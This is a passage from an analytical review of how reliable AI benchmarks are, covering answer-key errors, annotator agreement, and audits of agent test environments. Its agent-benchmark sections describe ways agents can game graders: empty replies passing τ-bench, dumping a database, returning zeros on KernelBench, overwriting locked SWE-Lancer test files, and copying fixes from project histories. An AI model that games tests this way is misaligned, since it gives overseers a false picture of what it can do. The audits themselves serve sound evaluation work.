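In 19 cases the language model had invented or overstated something. For example, it turned Wikidata's relation for compounds found in an organism into "produced by", and it described two unrelated capes as "twin headlands". In the remaining 4 cases, the model left out a step in a chain of relations. Wikidata records that the Nufenen Pass lies in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, but the model wrote that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps.

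Validity varied by field, from about 85% in geography and history to 66% in finance. Lee and colleagues also report an overall figure of 84% when they count the 30 questions with stale data as valid. That is a reasonable measure of how well the pipeline writes questions, but 76% is more useful to anyone running the test, because the grader will fail an agent that finds the current revenue figure when the key contains last year's. Even 76% may be a little high, since the annotators' two criteria did not include looking up each value afresh and they could have missed some stale answers.

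Annotators agreed on 76.1% of the 159 questions that received two independent verdicts, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.30. Alpha is low because annotators accepted most questions, which makes chance agreement high. If two people each rejected 22% of the questions at random, they would agree on about 66% of them, so 76% is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The usual minimum alpha for relying on such labels without further review is 0.667.

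Lee and colleagues regard 0.30 as typical when people look for uncommon errors. That is a fair point about the statistic, but the disagreements were mostly substantive. In 33 of the 38 disputed questions, reviewers disagreed about whether the model had made something up, whether the question was ambiguous, or both. Agreement was worst in biochemistry, with an alpha of 0.10. Lee and colleagues call the reviewers domain experts, but their professional experience was in evaluating question-answering systems and annotating language. An appendix includes the suggestion that specialists would help most in biochemistry.

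The paper's first author reviewed every annotation and gave the final verdict. The 76% figure therefore depends heavily on the judgement of one person, who also helped build the benchmark. Disputed questions make up 24% of those with two verdicts, so a stricter or more lenient adjudicator could have reached a noticeably different figure.

### Six models, apparently without tools

Lee and colleagues tested six models on the 268 valid questions, with three runs each. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, naming the right entity 86% of the time and giving the right answer 20% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 18.4% and Llama 4 Maverick 17.9%, both statistically tied with Opus. GPT-5.2 scored 10.6%, Qwen3-30B 10.0% and Mistral Small 3.2 6.8%. All three proprietary models have had successors since these tests in early 2026, so the 20% score doesn't show what current systems can do.

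It may not have been a good guide to agents even then. The questions are meant for agents with a browser and a code interpreter, but the tested models seem to have had neither. The prompt has instructions to think step by step and give an entity and a number, but none about tools. The listed settings include a limit on response length but nothing about tools, whereas those for the difficulty filter include a time limit for each tool call. Lee and colleagues also attribute low scores in finance and security to the rarity of company filings and vulnerability records in training data, which would matter much less to an agent that could open these documents.

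The scores fit this reading. In finance, the six models named the entity 86.8% of the time on average but answered only 5.6% of questions correctly. In security, the figures were 82.1% and 1.6%. In history, the models named the entity less often, 76.9% of the time, but had their highest accuracy, 25.1%. A model can easily identify a company from clues without having memorised a particular line in its accounts.

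If the models worked from memory, the 20% measures how often Opus could recognise an entity, recall the right values and do the calculation unaided, and does not measure browsing. The score is low partly by design, because the filter had removed questions that another model could answer from memory.

Results from another benchmark suggest that a model's score without tools is a poor predictor of its score with them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares models with and without search on BrowseComp, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% of the questions without tools and gained 49.4 points from search. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% without tools but gained only 28.5 points, so the two models' scores with search were close. On a new set of questions about recent events, every model scored below 2% without tools, but the models averaged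 between 28% and 43% with them.

DRBENCHER scores might rise just as sharply. Wrong property values caused 64% of Opus's failures and calculation errors caused another 15%. A browser and a Python interpreter are the obvious remedies for these. But gpt-oss-120b had both tools during the difficulty filter and still failed most of its attempts at every question the filter kept. Tools are not enough for that model, at least on questions selected because it fails them.

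If the tested models did have tools, the 20% would mean that a leading agent could usually identify the company or mountain in a question but then failed to look up a published number. That would be a striking weakness, and it would be hard to reconcile with Llama 4 Maverick beating GPT-5.2. Running the same models on the same questions with and without tools would settle the question.

### Whether accuracy falls as complexity rises

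Lee and colleagues checked their index against the six models' results, a step most designers skip when they assign levels to questions. Average accuracy was 18.8% at a CCI of 2, 11.1% at 3 and 7.4% at 4 or more. No model's accuracy rose from one level to the next, and a statistical test for a downward trend gives strong evidence that the overall decline is real.

The index is much less useful for predicting which questions models will fail. The rank correlation between CCI and accuracy is −0.22, where −1 would mean that accuracy always fell as complexity rose and 0 would mean no relationship. The subject of a question matters at least as much, as this breakdown shows, with the number of questions in brackets:

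| Field | CCI 2 | CCI 3 | CCI 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 34.7% (20) | 6.9% (4) | 6.8% (13) |
| Finance | 6.0% (37) | 6.1% (10) | 4.8% (22) |
| Geography | 13.9% (53) | 31.5% (3) | 11.1% (9) |
| History | 37.5% (24) | 15.6% (25) | 20.5% (13) |
| Security | 5.6% (3) | 2.3% (12) | 0.6% (20) |
| All | 18.8% (137) | 11.1% (54) | 7.4% (77) |

At a CCI of 2, accuracy ranges from about 6% in finance and security to 37.5% in history. A history question that compares two entities is, on average, more than three times as likely to get a correct answer as a finance question about one property of one company. Within finance, accuracy hardly changes with complexity.

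The mix of subjects also exaggerates the overall decline. Security questions are hard at every level, and they make up 26% of the questions with a CCI of 4 or more but only 2% of those with a CCI of 2. Weighting each subject equally at every level changes the three averages to roughly 19%, 14% and 10%. They still decline, although the middle figure depends heavily on three geography questions.

The index might look better in a fairer test. The difficulty filter discards easy questions. If most of those were simple, the simple questions that remain are unusually hard for their level, which would hide part of the relationship between the index and difficulty. Testing models on the unfiltered pool would show how much is hidden. If models had tools, the obscurity of a value in training data should also matter less, and the number of lookups might matter more.

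On the present evidence, the tick for complexity calibration is fair if it means that average accuracy falls from one complexity level to the next. It doesn't mean that two questions with the same CCI are about equally hard. Their difficulty can differ greatly, and matching questions by difficulty would require estimating it from solvers' responses.

### What the difficulty filter lets through

The filter keeps questions that gpt-oss-120b fails, so another model might have kept different ones. Lee and colleagues tested this by swapping the filtering model while leaving the generated questions unchanged. One filter kept 113 questions and the other kept 193. They had 89 questions in common, all with identical gold answers under both filters.

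The matching answers are expected, because the code computed them before either filter ran and a filter can only keep or discard a question. The result confirms that changing the filter doesn't alter the answer key, but it isn't evidence that the key is correct or that a different generating model would write equally good questions.

The 89 shared questions are 78.8% of the smaller set, which suggests that the two models find many of the same questions hard, but they are only 46% of the larger set. Of the 217 questions that passed at least one filter, 128 passed only one, so the choice of filtering model strongly affects which questions end up in the benchmark. The experiment doesn't show whether it would also affect the ranking of the models under test.

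A more serious worry is that the filter may collect faulty questions. A solver can fail because a question is hard or because the gold answer is wrong, and the filter cannot distinguish the two cases. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The figure was 28% among images that a single standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

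The arithmetic is simple. Let π be the share of faulty items before filtering, c the share of faulty items that survive and f the share of all items that survive. The share of survivors that are faulty is then

θ = πc / f

If one in ten of DRBENCHER's candidate questions had a wrong answer, and all of these passed a filter that kept 40% of candidates, a quarter of the remaining questions would be faulty. These numbers are invented, and Guo's figures can't be carried over directly because pictures are very different from research questions. But DRBENCHER's filter could plausibly concentrate errors in the same way. If the answer key contains an outdated revenue figure, an agent that finds the latest filing gets a different number, so the filter records a failure and keeps the question.

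Using the same model to write and filter questions adds another risk, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gets a biochemical relation wrong when writing a question may repeat the mistake when checking that question for ambiguity. Having people review a sample of the discarded questions would show whether the filter raises the error rate. If much less than 24% of the discarded questions were faulty, the filter would be raising it.

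Human review can undo the damage from filtering. To build ImageNet-A, people selected clear pictures of single objects from images that a classifier had misclassified. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet.

### Fresh questions and checked questions

Generating questions on demand may protect against contamination, but the published model scores come from the 268 questions left after people removed 86 from the original 354. Anyone who runs the generator again gets an unfiltered set like the original, with about a quarter of the questions faulty and unmarked.

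A freshly generated set might have fewer errors from stale data, since a company's revenue figure is less likely to be out of date an hour after the program fetches it than several months later. But even without those errors, 56 of the 354 questions (16%) would still have been invalid because of ambiguity, invented relationships and similar problems, which generating the questions again does not fix.

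The user can repeat the human review, but the answers go out of date in the meantime, and the questions become a fixed set that has to be kept secret. Finance is the worst affected because it has the lowest validity and the fastest-changing data.

New questions can also depend on old facts. Mount Fuji's height has long been in training data, so a model may answer even a newly worded question about it from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* addresses this by requiring each question to depend on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark's construction, and by excluding widely covered events. Models score below 2% on it without tools, which suggests that these restrictions work.

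Its 335 questions are also an example of fresh items that people did check. Human annotators wrote them after a filter had removed topics whose answers might change, such as box-office totals and league standings. Three verifiers assessed each question separately, and a fourth cross-checked their results. Several language models also proposed alternative answers, and people checked whether any of these fitted all the clues, which would make the question ambiguous. DRBENCHER could benefit from this check, since ambiguity was its second most common fault.

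A benchmark can be both fresh and checked, but the checking has to be repeated for each new set of questions. The facts in *LiveBrowseComp* will gradually enter the training data of newer models, and the benchmark will then need new questions and another round of review. DRBENCHER's low cost per question comes largely from skipping that work.

As a compromise, reviewers could check a random sample of each new set, which takes less work. If they found 24 faulty questions in a sample of 100, the true rate would probably lie between about 16% and 33%. Users could then judge how far to trust a score, but they wouldn't know which of the unchecked questions were faulty. They could also leave out the fields with the worst record, or have every finance question specify the reporting period so that a new filing doesn't change the answer.

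## Manual audits of answer keys

Human reviewers accepted only 76% of DRBENCHER's questions, and older datasets built on knowledge graphs have done worse. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from 16 of these datasets and reported that, on average, 57% were correct. Most of the datasets take their answers from database queries.

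### Sixteen knowledge-graph datasets

The two most widely used datasets in the audit are WebQSP and CWQ. Nearly 30 question-answering systems released between 2023 and 2025 reported results on one or both. WebQSP's questions come from Google's search suggestions, and annotators wrote a query for each. CWQ's makers used a program to extend those queries into more complex ones, then had people reword the resulting questions.

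Zhang and colleagues drew 300 random items from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the others. Two annotators with experience of such datasets reviewed each item separately and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged whether the answer was correct, whether the question was clear and, where there was a query, whether it matched the question. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample sizes:

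| Dataset | Where the answers come from | Items checked | Judged correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Queries written by people | 100 | 52.0% | 42–62% |
| CWQ | WebQSP queries extended by program | 300 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | Queries from templates | 60 | 38.3% | 27–51% |
| GrailQA | Generated queries | 60 | 30.0% | 20–43% |
| KQA Pro | Generated programs and queries | 60 | 66.7% | 54–77% |
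| FreeBaseQA | Published trivia answers | 60 | 98.7% | – |

The 60-item audit is enough to show that LC-QuAD has a serious problem, but too small to determine whether a third or a half of its items are sound.

The paper's figures also contain some small errors. FreeBaseQA's 98.67% is impossible with 60 items, since 59 correct would give 98.3% and 60 would give 100%. MetaQA, a set of questions about films, has a rate of 25% in the text and 20% in the table. The rates in the table average 55.9%, not the reported 57%. These errors don't change the overall finding. A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two annotators agreed before discussion. DRBENCHER's reviewers made similar judgements and often disagreed.

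### How a computed answer goes wrong

Running a query guarantees only that the answer follows from the query and the stored facts. Zhang and colleagues found examples of four kinds of error that this doesn't prevent.

For the question "Who is the daughter of Bill Clinton married to?", the dataset QALD-9-Plus wrongly gives Chelsea Clinton, the daughter herself, as the gold answer. A query would return this answer if it stopped one step early, before looking up her husband.

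WebQSP's gold answer to a question about who is president of Peru "now" is outdated. It is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. Freebase, the knowledge graph behind WebQSP, stopped being maintained the same year.

A question in GraphQuestions asks for the heraldic supporters of the British coat of arms. The answer key includes the lion but omits the unicorn.

A WebQSP question about what George Wilson does for a living is ambiguous because the name belongs to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a comic strip character and several athletes.

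Whether an outdated answer counts as an error depends on what the benchmark is for. If a system has to query a fixed copy of Freebase, Humala is the right output. Zhang and colleagues marked down one MetaQA answer partly because it left out a film from 2023, although MetaQA dates from 2018 and has its own film database. Their standard suits a test of whether systems know current facts, but it is harsh for a test of database lookup. The other three kinds of error are errors under either standard, although completeness can also depend on what a fixed database contains.

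FreeBaseQA has a good answer key, the cleanest in the audit, but its questions hardly test whether a system can use a knowledge graph. Its questions and answers came from public trivia sources, not from a query. They were then matched to facts in Freebase, and people checked the matches. The questions are also very simple, such as which ocean Madeira is in, which makes a correct key easier to achieve. GPT-4o answered 90.4% of them correctly without access to any database, or 95.7% when a model judge also accepted answers with different wording.

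### KGQAGen-10k

Zhang and colleagues then built their own dataset, KGQAGen-10k, to avoid both problems. Their program starts with an entity from a Wikipedia list of important topics and collects about 15 Wikidata facts linked to it. GPT-4.1 checks whether these facts can support a question of at least two hops. If they can't, GPT-4.1 chooses entities to explore further. Once the facts are sufficient, it writes a question, an answer and a query.

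The program runs the query and keeps the item if the result matches the model's answer. If not, a smaller model gets up to three attempts to rewrite the query. Of 15,451 generated items, 10,787 passed.

The team checked 300 of these with the same protocol as before and judged 289 correct, or 96.3%. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate is between about 94% and 98%. A bigger concern is that the team was judging its own dataset after criticising the others. Outside reviewers would provide much stronger evidence if they judged a shuffled mixture of old and new items without knowing which was which.

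The automatic check missed the 11 faulty items. One asks for the artist behind a work about the transit of Mercury, but the gold answer is the painting's title instead of the painter, Giacomo Balla. GPT-4.1 wrote both the answer and the query, so they can agree even when both contain the same mistake. Two other questions revealed their own answers, and two inherited errors from Wikidata.

The paper is also unclear about how strict the check is. In the main text, the query's results must be identical to the model's answers, but in an appendix any overlap is enough. The looser check would let through more items with missing or extra answers.

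KGQAGen-10k is much harder to answer from memory than FreeBaseQA. GPT-4o, again with no database, scored 45.3% on it under exact matching. The new dataset therefore seems clearly better, even if independent reviewers would probably find more than 4% of its items faulty.

### Closed-world and open-world answers

"Programmatic" can describe two different kinds of gold answer. In a *closed world*, the question contains everything that determines the answer, so it can be proved. In an *open world*, the answer depends on outside facts, and a program can only return what its data contain.

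Ren, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A²utoLPBench*, generate closed-world problems called linear programs, which ask for the best plan within fixed limits. Their program picks the solution first and then derives a problem to fit it. A small example in the same manner, about a bakery, shows how this works:

1. Choose the solution, such as 3 batches of bread and 2 of cake.
2. Choose what each batch uses. Bread takes 1 hour of oven time and 1 hour of labour, and cake takes 1 hour of oven time and 2 hours of labour.
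3. Set the limits to what the chosen plan uses, which is 5 hours of oven time and 7 hours of labour.
4. Choose a value for each hour, such as $20 for the oven and $10 for labour. Set the profit on each batch to the total value of the hours it uses, which gives $30 for bread and $40 for cake.

If x is the plan, A the table of hours per batch and λ the list of hourly values, the limits b and profits c are

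b = Ax = (5, 7) and c = Aᵀλ = (30, 40)

The chosen plan earns cᵀx = 30 × 3 + 40 × 2 = $170. To prove that no plan earns more, let x₁ and x₂ be the numbers of batches of bread and cake in any plan within the limits. Then

30x₁ + 40x₂ = 20(x₁ + x₂) + 10(x₁ + 2x₂) ≤ 20 × 5 + 10 × 7 = 170

The two brackets are the oven hours, which can't exceed 5, and the labour hours, which can't exceed 7. The gold answer needs no annotator or solver, and it will never go out of date.

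The proof covers only the algebra, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A language model turns the numbers into a word problem, and a program checks that every number appears in the text. Suppose the model wrote that the bakery must use "at least" 5 hours of oven time instead of "at most" 5. All the numbers would still be there, but the best plan would now be seven batches of bread, for a profit of $210, so the gold answer of $170 would be wrong.

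The construction also allows a shortcut. Because the program sets each limit to exactly what the solution uses, an agent can treat the limits as equations and solve them to get the right profit without looking for the best plan. In the bakery problem, solving x₁ + x₂ = 5 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 7 gives 3 and 2. This works for every problem built this way, whereas a real business usually has some resources left over. The items can therefore be a poor test of optimisation even if every answer in the key is correct.

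Open-world answers need a different safeguard because they can go out of date. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) classifies 46% of its 4,409 questions as having answers that change over time, including 10% that change in real time, such as share prices. For the fastest-changing questions, the team saved copies of web pages and knowledge-graph data while writing the questions. Anyone can later check an answer against the saved copy, which removes much of the problem of outdated answers but doesn't correct facts that were already wrong when they were saved.

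### Human-written keys

People make many mistakes too, so programmatic answers can be better than human-written ones without being perfect. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks to produce "platinum" versions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong, removing badly written questions and correcting wrong answers.

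The auditors removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions and corrected 1, or 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives 5%. They removed 41, 66 and 86 questions from three reading-comprehension sets of 250 each. From three sets of program-generated logic puzzles, they removed only 9 of 600 questions and corrected no answers. These puzzles are closed-world items, so the comparison supports programmatic answers where the program has all the facts it needs. The counts are minimums because the method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key.

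On 8 of the 14 benchmarks with comparable results, faulty items caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. On GSM8K, cleaning reduced the average model's errors from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half of the apparent errors were genuine model failures.

MMLU's error rate varies widely by subject. To create MMLU-Redux, 14 experts re-examined 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, but in virology the figure was 57%. Many of the virology questions had the wrong option marked as correct, possibly because of mistakes in extracting them from a textbook.

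Correcting the errors changed some rankings. When Gema and colleagues kept only the sound virology questions, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first in a group of ten models. Comparing that result with its 16th place on a long public leaderboard would exaggerate the rise. Only 43 sound questions remained, too few to establish a new ranking, and the four leaders were just three questions ahead of the last model.

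Experts can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues checked 100 mathematics questions that were also in MMLU-Redux and agreed with it on 99. On the remaining question, an MMLU-Redux annotator had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The hardest questions are also the hardest to check. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions written by experts in many fields. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe each question as having a known solution that is unambiguous and easy to verify, but later audits found questions that don't fit this description.

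For the Alibaba project *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final internal review. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The revised questions make up nearly half the total, but not all of them had wrong answers. In some, only the worked explanation was faulty, and most evaluations ignore the explanation.

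Two audits of HLE's physics questions found very different error rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 202 text-only questions and had physicists review the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of the failures to faults in the question or reference answer, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model, so at least 86 of the 202 questions (43%) were faulty.

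Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as an error. The 16 cases are faulty answers, while Ansari and colleagues also counted ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. The teams also used different samples. An error rate is hard to interpret without a definition of an error, and experts can reasonably disagree about which assumptions a physicist should supply without being told.

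After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise results from the selection, since removing 86 questions on which a model scores zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%. The three main models kept the same order, but GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6.3 to 13.8 points. The selection probably also favoured GPT-5.6-Sol in this comparison, because the audit could remove faulty questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed but not those where its answer matched an incorrect answer key.

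Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the physics of materials, avoids this bias. Experts reviewed every question, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, Claude Fable 5's from 53.5% to 85.2% and the open-weight model Kimi K3's from 61.5% to 84.2%. Kimi K3 fell from narrowly first of the three to third. It had led Fable 5 by 8 points and now trailed it by 1, though a 1-point gap is too small to mean much with 49 questions.

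HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in the firm's index of model ability. A refined set can still contain errors, though it should have fewer. For *The Missing Primitive* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, experts drew questions from both HLE and HLE-Verified and still had to remove faulty ones.

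### What key errors do to scores and rankings

Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's items are invalid and no system ever matches their gold answers. If q is the invalid share and a is a system's accuracy on valid items, its reported score is

S = (1 − q)a

When a perfect system scores 75%, a system with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.75 × 90 = 67.5%, and one with 95% scores 71.25%. The second system makes half as many real errors as the first, but a reader who sees 68% and 71% would think the two are nearly equal and both need a lot of improvement.

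The smaller gap is also harder to detect. An analyst who has only the two averages and applies the usual standard error needs about five and a half times as many items to distinguish the systems with the same confidence. An analyst with item-by-item results loses only the quarter of the items that provide no information, because items that both systems fail cancel out.

Errors of this kind can't reverse a ranking, apart from chance, because they multiply every score by the same number. A reversal becomes possible when systems sometimes match the faulty answers. If r is the rate at which a system does so, then

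S = (1 − q)a + qr

The weaker system scores higher if its r exceeds the stronger system's by more than (1 − q)/q times the true gap. If a quarter of items are faulty and the true gap is 5 points, its rate of matching faulty answers must be more than 15 points higher. With the same gap and MMLU's estimated 6.49% of faulty items, the rate would have to be about 72 points higher, so a reversal is very unlikely. If a quarter of items are faulty but the true gap is only 1 point, a difference of just over 3 points is enough.

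Systems can differ this much for several reasons. A model that has memorised the key will repeat its mistakes. Gema and colleagues suspect this happened in law and formal logic, where models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, though some of the faulty questions were only unclear and the key could still have been right. An older model may also match an outdated answer, such as Humala for the president of Peru, while an agent that searches for the current president is marked wrong.

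Invalid items that cluster in one subject can reverse a ranking even when no system's answers match the faulty keys. If most of the invalid items are in physics, a system that is strong in physics loses more points than its rivals.

Zhai and colleagues' results show that matching rates vary. On the questions they revised, Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 20.0% to 14.4% before the repairs and trailed it by 50.2% to 52.5% afterwards. Across all of HLE, the repairs broke one tie but otherwise left the ranking of the seven models with published scores unchanged. The gap between the best and worst model narrowed from 20.5 to 19.2 points, although the simple formula predicts that it would widen. The best model had less to gain from the corrections because it had already matched more of the original answers on the revised questions.

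## Audits of graders and test environments for agents

A correct answer key is not enough to evaluate an agent that books flights or repairs software. The test environment can prevent a capable agent from completing the task or let an incapable one pass through a shortcut, and the grader can incorrectly score the database, website or code that the agent leaves behind.

A test can pass an agent that did no work even when its answer key is right and the grader compares results with it correctly. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the simulated airline requests. In the requests it passed, the customer wants something the airline's rules don't allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader checks only that the database is unchanged, so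 an agent that returns an empty response also passes.

Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 38%. That is right for an agent that does nothing, but it overstates the error for a competent agent that reads the rules and refuses, because that agent deserves to pass. In practice, the scale for most agents starts at 38% instead of zero. An agent built on GPT-4o scored only 35%, so it must have made forbidden changes in some tasks where leaving the database alone would have been enough.

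An agent can score 40% by printing the entire database. In a few tasks, the grader searches the reply for a piece of text from the database, which a printout of the whole database is certain to include.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use agent benchmarks. They began with 78 benchmarks that eight leading AI companies had reported for recent models or that had won conference awards. They then chose 17 to study from those that require several steps or running commands. They drew the checks from good practice in these benchmarks, faults that other researchers had reported, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience.

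The first part has ten checks of task validity, such as whether the developer clears old data between tasks, keeps the answers out of the agent's reach and provides an automatic solver that proves each task can be done.

The second part covers outcome validity, and its checks depend on the grading method. A grader that searches for text must handle negation and agents that list every possible answer. A grader that inspects the final state should accept every correct outcome and also check things the agent had no reason to change, so that an agent can't pass after deleting an unrelated file.

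The third part has 13 checks on reporting, including protection against contamination, measures of uncertainty, the estimated effect of known flaws, and baseline scores for people and trivial agents, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten of the 17 benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Only GAIA came with a score for a trivial agent, a plain search engine. Testing a trivial agent is one of the easiest checks on the list, and it would have exposed τ-bench's problem before release.

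The totals combine faults of very different severity. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, is among the seven with task-validity flaws only because its instructions don't give the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, is also among the seven because an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Its tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can replace files in it without the password.

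The totals also can't show how common such flaws are in unaudited benchmarks. Even if the ten benchmarks were a random sample, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The sample was not random, since Zhu and colleagues favoured popular benchmarks with public code. Popular benchmarks may have more careful developers, or more people may have looked for their faults.

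### Faults that raise scores and faults that lower them

KernelBench tests whether agents can write correct and fast programs for graphics processors. Its grader runs the agent's program and a trusted one on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. The inputs vary in value but never in shape or memory layout, so a program that works for only one shape can pass.

Some of the functions also produce the same output for every input the grader uses. One subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, and a program that ignores its input and returns zeros will pass.

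Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by having a language model write more demanding tests, checking the tests by hand and running them on programs from an earlier project. The share of programs judged correct fell by 31 percentage points. The inflation in scores could be larger or smaller for agents that make other kinds of mistakes.

OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, had the opposite problem. Its grader relied on finding particular elements on live web pages, and it broke on 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks when the sites changed their layout or addresses. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that estimate assumes the agent would have passed every broken task, so it is best read as the largest possible loss. OSWorld's makers released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

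The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, its own test of whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched a log for a command without checking whether it had taken effect, which inflated success rates by 32.5 points. For another, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug, and it found that they could reach the target server directly, without attacking anything. Closing that route lowered their success rates by 10%.

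### SWE-bench Verified and its replacements

SWE-bench Verified was built more carefully than most agent benchmarks. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500. Hidden tests determine whether an agent's patch repairs the reported fault.

Some of the tests are too weak. One task concerns missing data in seaborn, a Python package for drawing charts. Its test removes both coordinates of the same data points, so a patch that stops with an error when only one coordinate is missing still passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found agents passing with wrong patches in about 5% of tasks. That was enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect, presumably because the leading scores were close together. (An appendix gives 41%, apparently after swapping the figures for two versions of the benchmark.)

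Other tests are too strict, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of one specific implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the task description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

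The audit found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so an agent relying only on the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The full number is probably higher, because the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and tasks whose tests accept wrong patches would mostly be in that group.

The strict tests also favoured models that had seen the answers, so they partly measured memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and in its reasoning, the model cited the later version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI also probed three models from different companies, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

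OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The research group Epoch AI still runs 484 of the tasks but labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Less than a year earlier, Zhu and colleagues had given SWE-bench Verified full marks on all ten task-validity checks, including the check that every task is solvable. They reasoned that each task came from a real fault that a developer had fixed. But that developer didn't have to guess what the hidden tests would cover. The expectation based on the checklist was reasonable, and only a review of individual tasks showed that it was wrong.

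OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall, but neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

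*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguous descriptions or overly strict tests. OpenAI's estimate also includes tests that are too weak, so the two audits may disagree less than they seem to.

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3% by the time of OpenAI's audit, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Weak tests explain part of the excess above 70%, and models can sometimes guess what a strict test requires. Copying may explain some of the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

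A developer can look for many of these faults before releasing a benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 programming tasks whose graders had to give a score of 1 to the reference solution and 0 to untouched code or a change with no effect. Nearly half of the tasks also have control patches, all of which the grader has to classify correctly. These include valid alternative solutions, lazy attempts and attempts to fool the grader. The first set of checks would catch a problem like τ-bench's, and a valid alternative solution would reveal a test that accepts only one function name. The tasks without control patches lack that second protection, which matters because Pigott selected the final tasks for their difficulty to current models, and selecting for difficulty can also select for faults.

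For benchmarks already in use, Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with the results of audits, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and, if a cleaner subset of tasks exists, a second score on that subset. The second score may be the most useful part, since it lets readers see whether the known faults change the ranking.

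### Grading short answers

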